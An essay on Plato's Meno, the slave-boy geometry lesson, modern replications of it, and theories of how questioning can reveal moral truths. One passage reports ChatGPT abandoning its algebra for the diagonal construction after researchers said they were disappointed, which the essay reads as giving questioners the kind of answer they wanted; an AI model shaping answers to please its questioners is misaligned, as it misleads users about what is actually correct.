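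In Lamb's translation of Plato's Meno, Socrates challenges Meno to catch him teaching or explaining anything just before he draws the diagonals. Meno could object when Socrates then introduces a line that nobody has mentioned, but he doesn't, and after the lesson he agrees that the slave's opinions were "all his own". They were his own in the sense that the slave sincerely held them, but he didn't come up with all of them himself.

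Socrates never asks the slave a misleading question about the diagonals, though one would have helped show whether he saw that they halve the squares. Socrates could have drawn a line from one corner of each square to the middle of an opposite side and asked, in the same tone, whether it cut the square in half. Such a line cuts off only a quarter. Someone looking at the drawing would probably have said no, while someone following Socrates' lead would have said yes.

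### Replies to the charge that Socrates told him

Many readers conclude that Socrates told the slave the answer in the form of questions. Stone (2010) reports in *On the Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno* that Roslyn Weiss calls the whole demonstration a "farce" that would convince only the gullible.

Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, gives much the same reply as Ebrey, that the slave judged the answers for himself. This is most convincing for the wrong answers. The slave rejects a side of 4 because he sees four squares where there should be two, and he rejects a side of 3 because he knows that nine is not eight. He would have had these reasons even if a child had asked the questions.

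The reply is weaker for the right answer but still has some force. The slave could have rejected the diagonal, and he had shown that he would admit when he was lost. When Socrates asks how big the tilted square is, the slave says, "I do not understand." Someone who only wanted to please would more likely have guessed. Socrates then suggests again that each diagonal cuts off half a square, and this time the slave counts the halves and gets eight.

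It is hard to know how free he felt to disagree. He was answering a stranger's questions in front of the man who owned him. Stone remarks that he also had to look Socrates in the eye, which a student doing exercises from a textbook does not. (The Greek word for him can mean a boy or a slave of any age, and Stone guesses that he was about as old as Meno.)

Stone doesn't think leading questions spoil the lesson, because he regards them as the normal way to teach mathematics. He mentions a calculus textbook that takes students step by step through a counterexample to a plausible but false principle, with a hint about how to finish. Many students who complete the exercise understand the argument, though they didn't invent it. Nearly everyone who knows how to double a square learned it from somebody else, and plenty of them can see why it works. So Weiss could be right that Socrates supplied the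 answer, even if the slave recognized that it was true.

Socrates also claims less for the slave than his critics sometimes suppose. He credits him only with true belief and says that knowledge would take many more questions. But he does claim to have taught him nothing. Stone defends this claim by arguing that, for Socrates, what people call teaching is just reminding. This makes the claim consistent, but it means the slave's success is no longer evidence for recollection. Meno was supposed to watch whether the slave was recollecting or learning from Socrates, and if all teaching is reminding, nothing he saw could have counted against recollection.

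Haslanger also replies that two people who didn't know the solution could have had a similar conversation, or one person could have had it alone. Something like this must be possible, because somebody discovered the solution without a teacher. But someone would still have had to think of drawing the diagonal. The lesson shows how they could check that idea, but we learn very little from it about how they would come up with it. This matters for virtue because Socrates says he doesn't know what virtue is, so he can't supply the key idea as he did when he drew the diagonal for the slave.

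Stone points out that when they discuss virtue, Socrates takes Meno through the same four steps as the slave: a confident answer, a refutation that leaves him at a loss, a new proposal from Socrates, and renewed confidence. The first time, Meno ends up agreeing that virtue is knowledge. Socrates then repeats the steps, and Meno agrees that it isn't.

This looks like guided agreement, although a sensible person also changes his mind when he hears a better argument. The slave was in a stronger position because he could have counted the halves again if Socrates had gone on to argue that the tilted square had an area of nine.

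### The midwife and the game of draughts

In the *Theaetetus*, a later dialogue about what knowledge is, Socrates again claims to teach nothing. He tells Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, that he is a midwife like his own mother, but for men's minds instead of women's bodies. Midwives were past childbearing age, and Socrates says that he too is barren, because he has no wisdom to give birth to. He says that some of the people who talk with him make astonishing progress, although they learn nothing from him and find many fine things in themselves. His most important task is to test whether what they produce is genuine or a phantom.

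The comparison of Socrates to a midwife only partly fits the geometry lesson. A midwife of ideas tests whether they are sound, and Socrates does help the slave see that the slave's two answers are false. But a midwife also delivers ideas that come from the other person, and Socrates introduced the diagonal himself.

Theaetetus is a better example of someone who finds things in himself. Shortly before Socrates mentions midwives, Theaetetus describes how he and a friend found a general way to classify lengths like √3 and √5, which no whole number or fraction can express. The side of the slave's eight-foot square is one of these. Theaetetus had seen his teacher prove particular cases, but he and his friend came up with the classification themselves. Even so, Socrates does more than deliver Theaetetus's ideas. When Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception, Socrates uses other philosophers'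 ideas to build this into an elaborate theory before refuting it.

In Book VI of the *Republic*, after Socrates argues that philosophers should rule, Plato's brother Adeimantus objects to the way he argues. Adeimantus says that nobody can contradict Socrates, but that his listeners feel each question leads them a little astray because they lack practice in question and answer. Their small concessions add up, and they end up far from where they started. He compares them to weak players of a board game like draughts, whom an expert gradually hems in until they have no moves left. They run out of replies without becoming any more convinced.

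Adeimantus's listeners could reasonably accept every step of an argument when they hear it and still doubt the conclusion, without being able to say which step was wrong. Suppose the argument has twenty steps, each independently 95% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is only about 36%. A listener who already had strong reasons to think the conclusion false would have even more cause to suspect a mistake.

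Socrates doesn't really answer this complaint. Adeimantus goes on to give the example that most lifelong philosophers seem to be odd or wicked, and the best of them useless. Socrates responds to the example by explaining why cities have no use for good philosophers. His explanation may be true, but it doesn't show that his questions weren't misleading.

In *Cross-Examining Socrates* (2000), John Beversluis defends the people Socrates questions in the early dialogues. He thinks commentators have been too ready to blame them for being slow or dishonest, and that the people questioned often had good reason to resist, because Socrates' arguments against them were bad, as the one against Polus was. But people can also use Adeimantus's complaint to avoid any long argument whose conclusion they dislike. A listener who has doubts should try to find the faulty step, and a fair questioner should let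 him go back and look for it.

Small errors are less likely to build up in the slave's lesson than in an argument about justice, because the lesson is short and he can check the result by counting.

### What happened when others took the lesson

In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) turned the lesson into a script of fifty questions to find out whether people today would answer as the slave did. Battro (2012), one of the researchers, describes the experiment in *Neurosciences and the human person*. An experimenter questioned 58 high-school and college students one at a time, with pen and paper for the figures. The script branches at the points where the slave goes wrong, and the experimenter followed the slave's branch only with students who had made exactly the same mistake.

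On 28 of the fifty questions, every student gave the same answer as the slave. Most of the slave's answers amount to yes or no, and many of the questions make it obvious which one Socrates wants, so this agreement is less remarkable than it sounds. The mistakes are more striking. Where the slave made one, the great majority of students made the same one, although many other wrong answers were possible. This suggests that Plato knew how beginners think about squares. Battro adds that a colleague in Shanghai got similar results from Chinese students, but he cites only a personal communication.

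After the students had reached the diagonal, the experimenter gave them a square of a different size and asked them to double it. Almost half failed. Battro calls this a complete surprise and concludes that the method, by itself, doesn't teach very efficiently.

*Producing or reproducing reasoning* (Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman, 2017) reported a classroom version with a control group, using teenagers at two science camps in Patagonia. At one camp, 41 students had a forty-minute lesson based on the script and wrote down their answers to 23 questions. At the other, 40 students did a quiet activity. Both groups then received the same geometry problems, with three minutes for each, and had to show in words or a drawing why an answer was right.

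The researchers left out nine of the students who had the lesson, because they couldn't answer its last question. Of the rest, 57% could then double a square, compared with none of the control group. Counting the nine as failures lowers the success rate to a little over 40%. The test square was two by two, the same size as in the lesson, so the students who failed couldn't repeat what they had just done.

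Other problems helped show what the successful students had learned. Some required using the diagonal in a new way, such as drawing a square with half or eight times the area of the original. Others didn't need the diagonal, such as drawing a rectangle with twice the area.

| Group | Correct on problems related to the diagonal | Correct on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 11% | 53% |
| Lesson, but couldn't double the square | 17% | 56% |
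| Lesson, and could double the square | 63% | 69% |

The three groups didn't differ significantly on problems that didn't need the diagonal, so the successful students probably weren't just better at geometry to begin with. The lesson probably gave them something specific that they could use on other problems. On the diagonal problems, the small difference between the students who failed to double the square and those who had no lesson could easily be chance.

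We can't tell from this experiment whether questions work better than explanations, because no group of students simply heard the solution. But it does show that we can infer little from a lesson that ends where Socrates' does. Goldin and colleagues point out that if they had stopped at that point, 78% of the students would have passed.

### What failure on a new case shows

A diagonal cuts a square of any size in half. Someone who sees that this is why the method works has no reason to treat a three-foot square differently from a two-foot one. So if a student accepts the solution for one square but can't use it on another, he probably hasn't grasped the reason for it. He may have followed each step and believed the conclusion without recognizing its truth.

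A student may also fail because he understood and then forgot, or because he ran out of time. A few students in the classroom study failed to double the square but later solved a problem that needs the same construction, doubling a swimming pool without cutting down the trees at its corners. The researchers suggest that the extra time had let them put together what they had learned. A single failure straight after a lesson is therefore good evidence that a student hasn't yet understood, but not that the lesson didn't help him.

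Socrates could also say that he expected this, since he never thought one lesson was enough. That would explain why students fail on harder problems. It explains less well why some of them couldn't double a square of the same size a few minutes later, because they no longer seemed to have even the true belief.

Brain recordings haven't settled what goes on in the students who fail. In *The teaching and the learning brain*, Holper, Goldin and colleagues (2013) measured activity at the front of the brain in seventeen pairs of teachers and students during the lesson. The students who could later apply the solution showed less activity than those who couldn't. Battro thinks they were working more efficiently. Goldin and colleagues speculate that the others showed more activity because they may have been forming new knowledge they couldn't use yet. With so few pairs and two different interpretations,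 the result adds little to what the second square already shows.

Doubling a second square doesn't prove understanding either, because a student could have memorized the rule "use the diagonal". He could be tested with a rectangle instead. To double the area of a rectangle of two feet by three while keeping its proportions, he has to multiply both sides by √2, and the rectangle's own diagonal gives neither length. A student who understands the original solution can adapt it by drawing a square on each side of the rectangle and using the diagonals of those squares, 2√2 and 3√2 feet, as the new sides. The new area is 12 square feet, twice the original 6.

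The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* describes a study in which Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave this problem to ChatGPT. They began by imitating Socrates' questions about the square. ChatGPT-4 solved the problem with algebra and didn't make the slave's mistake, even when they tried to prompt it. When they objected that its answer was only approximate, it kept using algebra. When they said they were disappointed that it couldn't find an "elegant and exact" solution, it gave the one that uses the diagonal.

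The objection was unfair, because 2√2 is exactly the length of the diagonal, and only its decimal form is approximate. So when ChatGPT switched to the diagonal, it was giving its questioners the kind of answer they were asking for, not correcting an error. It had learned about Plato's lesson in training and could describe it in full when asked, so in a fairly literal sense it already had the solution.

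ChatGPT went back to algebra for the rectangle. According to the mathematician Tony Phillips, who discusses the exchange in *Tony's Take October 2025* (2025), a column of the American Mathematical Society, the researchers, Marco and Stylianides, asked whether its "beautiful solution with the diagonal" could be adapted. ChatGPT took this to mean the diagonal of the rectangle, noted correctly that this wouldn't work, and wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution. Marco and Stylianides think it must have improvised this, since the claim is unlikely to have been in its training data. Phillips thinks ChatGPT may have failed to find a solution in what it had learned. The question could also have misled it, because the researchers mentioned a diagonal without saying which shape's diagonal they meant.

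The researchers then showed ChatGPT the correct construction for the rectangle. With some prompting, it used the same technique to double an equilateral triangle. Phillips thinks it learned this during the conversation, although its training data could have included a similar construction. If he is right, ChatGPT applied an idea to a new case after being told it outright.

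## What could make people able to recognize moral truths, if not an earlier life?

People may be able to recognize moral truths because they are born with moral principles, because most of each person's beliefs must be true, because their judgements and principles can correct one another, or because some moral claims need only be understood to be recognized as true. Each explains how questioning could change a person's mind for the better, but none guarantees that it will. The last, that some moral truths are self-evident, comes closest to explaining recognition, but people who seem to understand such claims equally well still disagree about them. Some philosophers conclude that there are no independent moral truths to recognize.

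### What the geometry lesson leaves out

Plato gives no moral counterpart to the geometry lesson in the *Meno*. The slave finds the side of a square with twice the area of the original, but Socrates and Meno never recollect what virtue is. Gentzler considers the objection that Socrates needed a successful demonstration in ethics, and explains why this would be hard to give. To count it as a success, Socrates would already have to trust his questioning to lead to moral truths, which is what the demonstration was supposed to show.

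Someone who doubts the slave's answer can count the half-squares without relying on Socrates' questions. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates explains why ethics is different. People who disagree about a number do the arithmetic, and people who disagree about size or weight measure or weigh. The disagreements that turn people into enemies, he says, are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad.

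He makes the contrast a little too sharp. The slave could not have found the exact length of the diagonal with a ruler, and people settle many moral disputes by finding out facts, such as whether a medicine does more harm than good. But when two people agree about all the facts and still disagree about what is right, they have nothing like a pair of scales to settle the question.

If nobody remembers virtue from an earlier life, we need another reason to think that people under questioning tend to keep their true moral beliefs and give up their false ones. Questioning can expose a false belief only if that belief conflicts with a true one, and people must then be more inclined to drop the false belief than the true one. Gentzler mentions a possible mental mechanism that detects each false belief and produces another belief to contradict it, but she rejects this as ad hoc. It is more plausible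 that people have some general source of true moral beliefs.

Suppose that Nora has promised to help her friend Sam move house on Saturday. A colleague then asks for the same help on the same day. The colleague has more stairs, so helping her would do very slightly more good, even after allowing for Sam's disappointment and for any damage to people's trust in promises. Nora plans to help the colleague. A friend asks her some questions, and she finds that she believes three things:

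- One should always do whatever does the most good.
- Helping the colleague would do slightly more good than helping Sam.
- It would be wrong to break a promise for such a small gain.

Nora gives up the first belief and helps Sam. She could have given up the third instead. Another friend might have asked whether she would break the promise to save a life, then to save someone's finger, then to spare someone an afternoon of pain. The friend might then have asked why a slightly smaller gain should change her answer. Utilitarians, who accept the first belief, think Nora kept the wrong one. Suppose for now that she kept the right one. What could have led her to it?

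### Inborn principles

The German philosopher G. W. Leibniz admired the geometry lesson but didn't believe in an earlier life. In his dialogue replying to John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he argues that an earlier life only postpones the problem, because the soul would have needed some inborn knowledge then too.

Locke thought that the mind starts out like an empty page. He argued that no moral rule has everyone's agreement, and that some societies have allowed parents to abandon their infants to die. Leibniz replied that a principle can be inborn without everyone noticing it. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already outline a figure, which a sculptor must work to uncover. People uncover inborn truths by attending to them carefully and methodically, and questions can direct their attention. Instincts also lead them part of the way toward these truths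 before they have any argument. Leibniz says that people act humanely by instinct because it pleases them, and by reason because it is right.

Leibniz also has an answer to the contrast in the *Euthyphro*. He says that if geometry conflicted with people's passions and interests as much as morality does, they would dispute and violate Euclid's proofs almost as often. This explanation may fit Meno, who owned slaves and so had a reason not to look too closely at slavery. But it doesn't explain why people who don't know Nora or Sam and have nothing to gain still disagree about Nora's promise. Euclid also had proofs, and nobody has produced one about promises that philosophers generally accept.

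Leibniz would say the questions drew Nora's attention to something she was already disposed to accept. He would also expect her to be able to find a reason for it. He admits that the rule that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us can't be taken quite literally, since everyone would like more than a fair share. He thinks its real point is that we judge more fairly when we adopt other people's point of view. So Nora might imagine herself as Sam, with the van hired and the boxes packed, relying on a friend who now plans to help someone with more stairs. But she can also imagine herself as the colleague, and the rule doesn't determine which of them should count for more.

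Even if Nora was born with a disposition to keep promises, it could lead her to believe something false. Leibniz doesn't think that being inborn proves a belief true. He agrees with Locke that people call their prejudices "innate" to avoid defending them, and he wants a proof of every principle that isn't basic. But his confidence in ethics depends on religion. He holds that God engraved the moral law in the soul, and that some rules of justice can't be fully demonstrated without assuming that God exists and the soul is immortal. Someone who doesn't share these beliefs needs another reason to trust Nora's instinct.

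The modern hypothesis of an innate moral grammar does not rely on God. John Rawls compared moral reasoning with linguistic reasoning in 1971, and the legal scholar John Mikhail later developed the comparison into a theory. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway train from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one, but wrong to stop the train by throwing a man in front of it. Yet few can state a rule that separates the two cases. Mikhail infers that they unconsciously apply rules that distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is only a side effect. He argues that nobody teaches children such rules, so children must be born ready to develop them, much as they are born ready to develop a grammar.

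If Nora has an inborn rule about promises, she will keep judging that she should help Sam, however her friend varies the question. Her principle about doing the most good, which she perhaps picked up from a book, has no inborn rule behind it, so she gives it up. (The best-known evidence for moral grammar concerns physical harm, and a rule about promises would need evidence of its own.) But questioning would lead her to the same answer if the inborn rule were mistaken. Sharon Street has argued that our basic moral tendencies evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and that this gives us no reason to expect them to be true. If people have an inborn tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, for example, questions about one case after another could bring it out and make them more confident in it.

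A defender of moral grammar could reply that nobody thinks English speakers are wrong about English grammar as a whole. A sentence is grammatical because their shared rules allow it, and no further fact could make those rules wrong. But Gentzler observes that the grammar comparison suits Rawls better than Plato, because Rawls was describing the structure of people's moral sense, while Plato thought that inquiry uncovers facts independent of anyone's mind. If morality is like grammar in this respect, Nora's rule can't be mistaken, but she has discovered only how people like her judge.

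### Whether most beliefs have to be true

Davidson writes in *Plato's Philosopher* that removing inconsistencies "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge". If Nora had given up her belief about the promise, she would have been just as consistent but would have lost a true belief. Davidson thinks Plato saw this problem, tried several other ways of reaching the truth, lost faith in each, and late in life returned to something like Socrates' questioning.

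On Davidson's reading, Plato assumed that there is "enough truth in everyone" for people to learn what a good life is. The phrase comes from *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics* (Gjesdal, 2014), which compares Davidson's reading of Plato with that of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Davidson's main example is the late dialogue *Philebus*, where Socrates changes his mind during the conversation. In the early dialogues, Davidson says in a passage Gjesdal quotes, the other person is always the one who turns out to have inconsistent opinions. If everyone has enough truth in them to correct a mistake, we would expect the questioner to learn something occasionally too.

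Vlastos had tried to support his assumption (A), that a false moral belief always comes with true beliefs that contradict it, by appealing to Socrates' experience. Davidson had a more general argument. It comes from his account of how someone could interpret a speaker whose language she doesn't know:

1. At first, the interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances.
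2. If he accepts a certain sentence when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, her best guess is that the sentence means "it is raining".
3. Guessing like this throughout his language makes most of his simpler beliefs come out true.
4. If no interpretation did so, she would have no grounds for saying what his beliefs were about, or that he had any.
5. So anyone who has beliefs must have mostly true ones.

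Davidson says that this is part of what it means to have beliefs, not a lucky accident. Mistakes are possible only against a background of agreement. If a man says there is a whale in his bath, we can call him wrong about whales only if he is right about many other things, such as what a bath is. Otherwise we would suspect that he meant something else by "whale".

It isn't clear that the argument covers moral beliefs. If Nora has ten thousand beliefs and only a hundred of them are about right and wrong, she could be mistaken about all hundred while 99% of her beliefs were true. Davidson tries to extend the argument to values. He thinks an interpreter can't work out what a person wants without finding that they both want many of the same things. But wanting something isn't the same as judging it right, and Davidson grants that there is no simple connection between what people prefer and what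 they judge they ought to do.

A better reply would be that people have to apply moral words correctly in a fair number of cases before we can say they have moral beliefs. If a foreign word applied to everything people did on Tuesdays and nothing else, nobody would translate it as "wrong". This limits how mistaken Nora can be, but not very strictly. We understand Meno when he says that slaves have a virtue of their own. He could have been right about theft, lying and cruelty to citizens but wrong about slavery, and his language would have been no harder to interpret.

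Even if most moral beliefs are true, questioning may not expose the false ones. An encyclopedia can be accurate on nearly every page and still give the wrong year for a battle that no other entry mentions, so comparing entries would never reveal the mistake. Nora's principle about doing the most good is easier to expose because it applies to every choice she makes, and so conflicts with her views about promises, gratitude and fair shares. If most of those views are true, she can keep more of what she believes by giving up the principle. On Davidson's argument, then, questioning is more likely to correct a sweeping moral theory than a narrow prejudice, which may not conflict with much else.

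Philosophers also disagree about whether Davidson's argument supports moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone thinks. The dissertation *Donald Davidson and moral realism* argues that it does, because Davidson treats coherence as an adequate test of truth, and moral beliefs that pass this test can therefore be true. Engel argues in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* that it falls short of genuine realism. Engel's conclusion seems more likely. Rain causes a speaker's beliefs about rain, and this connects those beliefs to the facts. A broken promise can likewise cause people to believe that someone has broken a promise. If it also causes them all to believe that he did wrong, this shows only that they agree, and they would also agree if they had all been brought up with the same mistake.

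### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's method starts from considered judgements, the judgements people make when they are calm, well informed and not protecting their own interests. Nobody has to show in advance that most moral beliefs are true. People look for principles that would explain their considered judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they find less credible on reflection, and continue until their principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result "reflective equilibrium". In the wide version, people also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

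Nora's change of mind is an example. She is more confident that she should help Sam than that she should always do the most good, so she revises the principle. Perhaps she now thinks that people should do the most good unless they have promised otherwise, in which case only a much larger gain can justify breaking their word. This explains why she may break her promise to Sam if an injured stranger needs a drive to hospital, but not if somebody else merely has more stairs. Her friend could test the new principle by asking about a promise that Sam obtained by lying to her, and she would probably have to revise it again.

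Suppose Omar starts with the same three beliefs but is most confident that people should do the most good. He gives up the belief about the promise and can explain why it seemed so convincing. The habit of keeping promises does a lot of good, so parents train their children to feel guilty about breaking them, and this feeling persists in the rare cases where breaking one would be better. Omar considers Nora's theory and finds he can explain her judgements too. He and Nora have both done what Rawls recommends, but they disagree about whether Nora may help her colleague.

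When the method leads two people to opposite answers like this, at most one of them is right, so on such questions the method can't be right more than half the time. Gentzler quotes Rawls's remark that even if everyone reached wide reflective equilibrium, "many contrary moral conceptions may still be held". She suggests that this may be why he saw the method as a way to discover which moral conceptions people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions, rather than objective moral truths.

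She thinks Socrates would have set a higher standard, accepting only what she calls an "ideal" reflective equilibrium, which no further reflection or experience could upset. Nora or Omar might think of a case tomorrow that changes their mind, so their disagreement today doesn't show that they would still disagree in an ideal equilibrium. But it is hard to see how either could know they had reached it. And if Omar started further from the truth than Nora, more reflection might only make his mistake more elaborate.

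Any method of moral inquiry has to start from what people already believe, as Davidson also insists, so Rawls's method isn't especially at fault for doing so. If people's considered judgements are a little better than guesses, comparing them carefully could improve on them. But reflective equilibrium can't show that they are better than guesses. It organizes people's starting beliefs and removes some mistakes, so it will lead Nora towards the truth only if something else has made her starting beliefs reliable, such as inborn principles or an ability to see that certain claims are true.

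### Self-evident moral claims

Some philosophers think people do have the ability to recognize moral truths. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that certain moral principles are self-evident, including that making a promise creates a duty to keep it. He called this a *prima facie* duty, meaning one that settles what to do unless a weightier duty opposes it. By "self-evident" he meant that someone who is mature enough to understand the principle and gives it enough attention needs no further evidence for it, just as they need none for a mathematical axiom. The principle need not be obvious to everyone, and children may not see it at all.

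Ross used an example much like Nora's. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone who was promised nothing. If only the amount of good mattered, we would have to break the promise for one extra unit. Ross thought we plainly don't believe this.

On Ross's view, Nora thought about having given Sam her word, and saw that her promise was a reason in itself, apart from any good it brings about. Unlike the other candidates, this fits the definition of recognition quite closely, because Nora accepts the claim by understanding what makes it true. The slave accepted in a similar way that a diagonal cuts a square in half, which he may simply have seen in the drawing.

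Ross thought it self-evident that promises create a duty, and he also believed that we have a duty to do good. But he didn't think anyone could prove which duty is weightier when the two conflict. A person has to consider the particular case and form an opinion that may be wrong. So Nora might know that her promise counts against helping the colleague, but her conclusion that it outweighs the extra stairs is only a reasonable judgement. She was certainly right to drop the word "always" from her principle about doing good.

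Robert Audi has more recently defended a modest version of Ross's view. He holds that a truth is self-evident if an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it. Someone can understand such a truth without believing it straight away, and some self-evident truths take a good deal of reflection. One example is "if there have never been any siblings in a family, there have never been any first cousins in it", which is true because nobody can have a first cousin unless one of their parents had a brother or sister. Socrates' questions could likewise help Nora to understand a moral claim without giving her evidence for it. Audi also denies that self-evidence makes people infallible, so someone can be justified in believing a self-evident claim and still be willing to hear objections.

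The obvious difficulty is Omar, who can explain what a promise is, when a person is released from one and why people make them, but still denies that promises matter apart from the good they do. If he understands the claim as well as Nora does, understanding it doesn't seem to be enough. Worse, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, considered impartially, one person's good matters no more than another's. Someone who starts from that principle may find Omar's conclusion more natural than Nora's.

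Audi's followers can answer that someone can be justified in believing something without believing it. Omar's understanding may give him a good reason to accept Ross's principle, but he may ignore that reason because he is attached to his theory. People do sometimes talk themselves out of things they can see. But Omar could likewise say that Nora understands Sidgwick's principle and ignores it because her parents made her feel guilty about broken promises. Without a way to tell adequate understanding from strong conviction, each can accuse the other of not having understood.

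One could test their understanding by changing the example. If Nora sees why promises matter, she should realize that she is free to help the colleague once Sam tells her his brothers can do the lifting. She should also see that it makes no difference whether Sam would ever find out she had lied about being ill. Someone who only memorized "keep your promises" would probably get the first case wrong. This test can separate people who grasp Nora's view from people who repeat it, but it can't show that the view is true, because Omar could also pass by working out what Nora would say.

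The geometry lesson avoids this trouble. If somebody denied that a diagonal halves a square, the slave could fold the square along the line and show him that the two parts match. Nora can't show Omar anything similar. Her claim may still be self-evident, since a truth doesn't become false because someone fails to see it. But disagreement with a careful person should make her less confident that she has seen a truth rather than just found a claim convincing.

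### If there is nothing independent to recognize

Perhaps Nora and Omar can't settle their disagreement because there is no fact about promises apart from what people value. In that case, questions help people form a moral view or make an existing one more definite, rather than find a moral truth that was already there.

One way to reach this position is to change what "true" means. In the boldest form of the coherence theory of truth, as Davidson describes it, all the beliefs in a consistent set are true, because their truth consists in their fitting together. Socrates could then show that beliefs are true by showing that they are consistent. *Socratic Elenchus and the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that he can claim to have proved anything only if consistency is sufficient for truth, and that it is sufficient only on a theory of this kind. But Nora's beliefs are consistent and so are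 Omar's, so on the boldest form of the theory it is true both that she ought to keep her promise and that she ought to break it.

Metaethical constructivists restrict the idea to values. (They are unrelated to the "constructivist" readings of the elenchus that Benson rejects, on which it can show a thesis to be false.) Street, for example, holds that a person's judgement about what she has reason to do is correct if it follows from everything else she values together with the non-moral facts. She can still be mistaken. Suppose Nora cared a great deal about being someone her friends can rely on, but hadn't noticed that she was about to let one of them down. Then her first plan was wrong by her own standards, and the questions helped her recognize a fact about what her values commit her to.

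Gadamer's reading of Plato is similar in some ways, though he wasn't taking part in this debate. As Gjesdal explains it, he thought conversation realizes and shapes the human good. He saw knowledge of the good as a way of understanding oneself, not as something only the wise have. He says everyone must be able to answer Socrates' question about the good "because it asks him about himself". This would explain why Socrates insists that people say only what they believe. An insincere answer is useless if Socrates is asking what someone's own life commits him to, whereas a geometry student can follow a proof from premises he doubts.

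A disturbing consequence of Street's view is that some people may have no reason to be decent. She accepts that a tyrant who valued torture above everything else, and whose other values all fitted with this, would be making no mistake by his own standards. The same reasoning applies to a more ordinary person like Meno. If his acceptance of slavery fitted with everything else he valued, questions could not have shown him that slavery was wrong, because from his standpoint it wouldn't have been. Most people are more certain that slavery is wrong than they are of any theory about what makes moral claims true, which is a good reason to doubt Street's.

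Christine Korsgaard, who also calls herself a constructivist, tries to avoid this result. She argues that anyone who values anything must value their own capacity to choose and act for reasons, and that consistency requires them to value it in everyone else. If she is right, Meno was already committed to respecting the people he owned, and a patient questioner could have helped him see this. But Meno might have replied that he valued his own capacity to choose because it was his, and asked why that committed him to valuing anyone else's. Many philosophers doubt that Korsgaard can answer this.

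Constructivism also makes it harder to say when a questioner has misled someone. If moral truth is independent of what people think, a friend whose questions persuade Nora to adopt a false view has led her into error, even if she is satisfied with it. On Street's view, the friend misleads her only if the new view conflicts with the rest of her values or rests on a mistake about the facts. Before the conversation, Nora may have had no preference between keeping her word and doing the most good. Questions about Sam might then have led her to put promises first, while questions about fingers and afternoons of pain might have led her to agree with Omar. Either view could fit everything else she cared about. Neither friend would have led her away from the truth, but whichever spoke to her first would have decided what she came to value.

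## What happens to people's moral beliefs when they are questioned?

Questioning can change people's moral beliefs, at least for several hours. But people usually keep a moral decision after reading reasons against it, and many will argue for the opposite of an answer they gave a few minutes earlier without noticing that anything has changed. These findings come from psychology experiments with ordinary volunteers, and they help show how much it would have mattered which of Nora's two friends questioned her first.

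### A counterexample to a principle

Nora gave up a general principle because it conflicted with her judgement about a single promise. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether other people do the same. They used the principle that in life-or-death situations one should always "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with it, often strongly, but nearly everyone also thinks it would be wrong to take one patient's organs, killing him, to save five others.

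In the first experiment, Horne and colleagues recruited 195 people online and had them judge six short stories. About half read the organ case last, while the others finished with a story that had no moral content. Everyone then rated six statements, beginning with the principle, by sliding a marker along a line. The line had no numbers, which made it hard to repeat an earlier answer from memory. The computer recorded each position as a score from 0 to 100. About six hours later, 67 participants came back and rated the principle again, without rereading the organ case.

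Among those who came back, people who had read the organ case agreed with the principle less than the comparison group did, by 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.79 means that about 79% of the comparison group agreed with the principle more than the average reader of the organ case did.

The researchers ran a second experiment to test whether people revised the principle only because they were asked about it while the organ case was fresh in their minds. Of the 373 people who started, 117 finished. Some were asked about the principle only in the evening, and among them, those who had read the organ case still agreed with the principle less than those who hadn't. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who hadn't read the case would agree more with the principle about 67% of the time,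 where 50% would mean no difference. So people seem to have noticed the conflict without prompting, unlike Charmides.

Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the researchers inferred the change by comparing groups. That is reasonable when the stories are assigned at random, but only about a third of the participants returned for the evening session. Those who dropped out had given similar morning ratings to those who returned, which makes it less likely that they would have changed the result.

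It is harder to say what the participants changed their minds about. Someone who agrees that doctors should use "whatever means necessary" may be thinking of overtime and borrowed ambulances. When he reads the organ case, he realizes that the phrase covers killing and withdraws his agreement to a claim he never meant to endorse. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people could read the principle in this weaker way, though they think the mention of life and death would have made people think of killing.

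People also readily accept statements containing "always" or "all". Lerner (2013) cites research showing that they often accept false generalizations such as "All ducks lay eggs". Someone who says this doesn't believe that male ducks lay eggs, so mentioning males would change his wording more than his beliefs. Some participants may have treated the principle about saving lives in the same way. If so, questioning helped them state their views more accurately, which is useful, but less so than discovering that they had been wrong.

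We also can't tell from the experiment whether the participants' beliefs became truer. A utilitarian would say that they, like Nora, gave up the wrong belief.

In other experiments, people's judgements about a case changed. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, describe one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who used cases like the two about the runaway train. Participants all judged the same stories about diverting the danger and killing a man by direct physical contact, but the order varied. Those who judged the physical killing first rated the diversion about half a point worse, on a seven-point scale, than those who judged the diversion first.

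The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that people who do this see no important difference between the two cases and give both the same verdict to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that the experiments didn't test this explanation and that psychologists have proposed others. Whatever the explanation, some people's verdicts on the diversion depended on what the researcher had asked just before. This is a mild form of guided agreement. The half-point shift is less than a tenth of the scale, so the order of the questions would have reversed few firm opinions.

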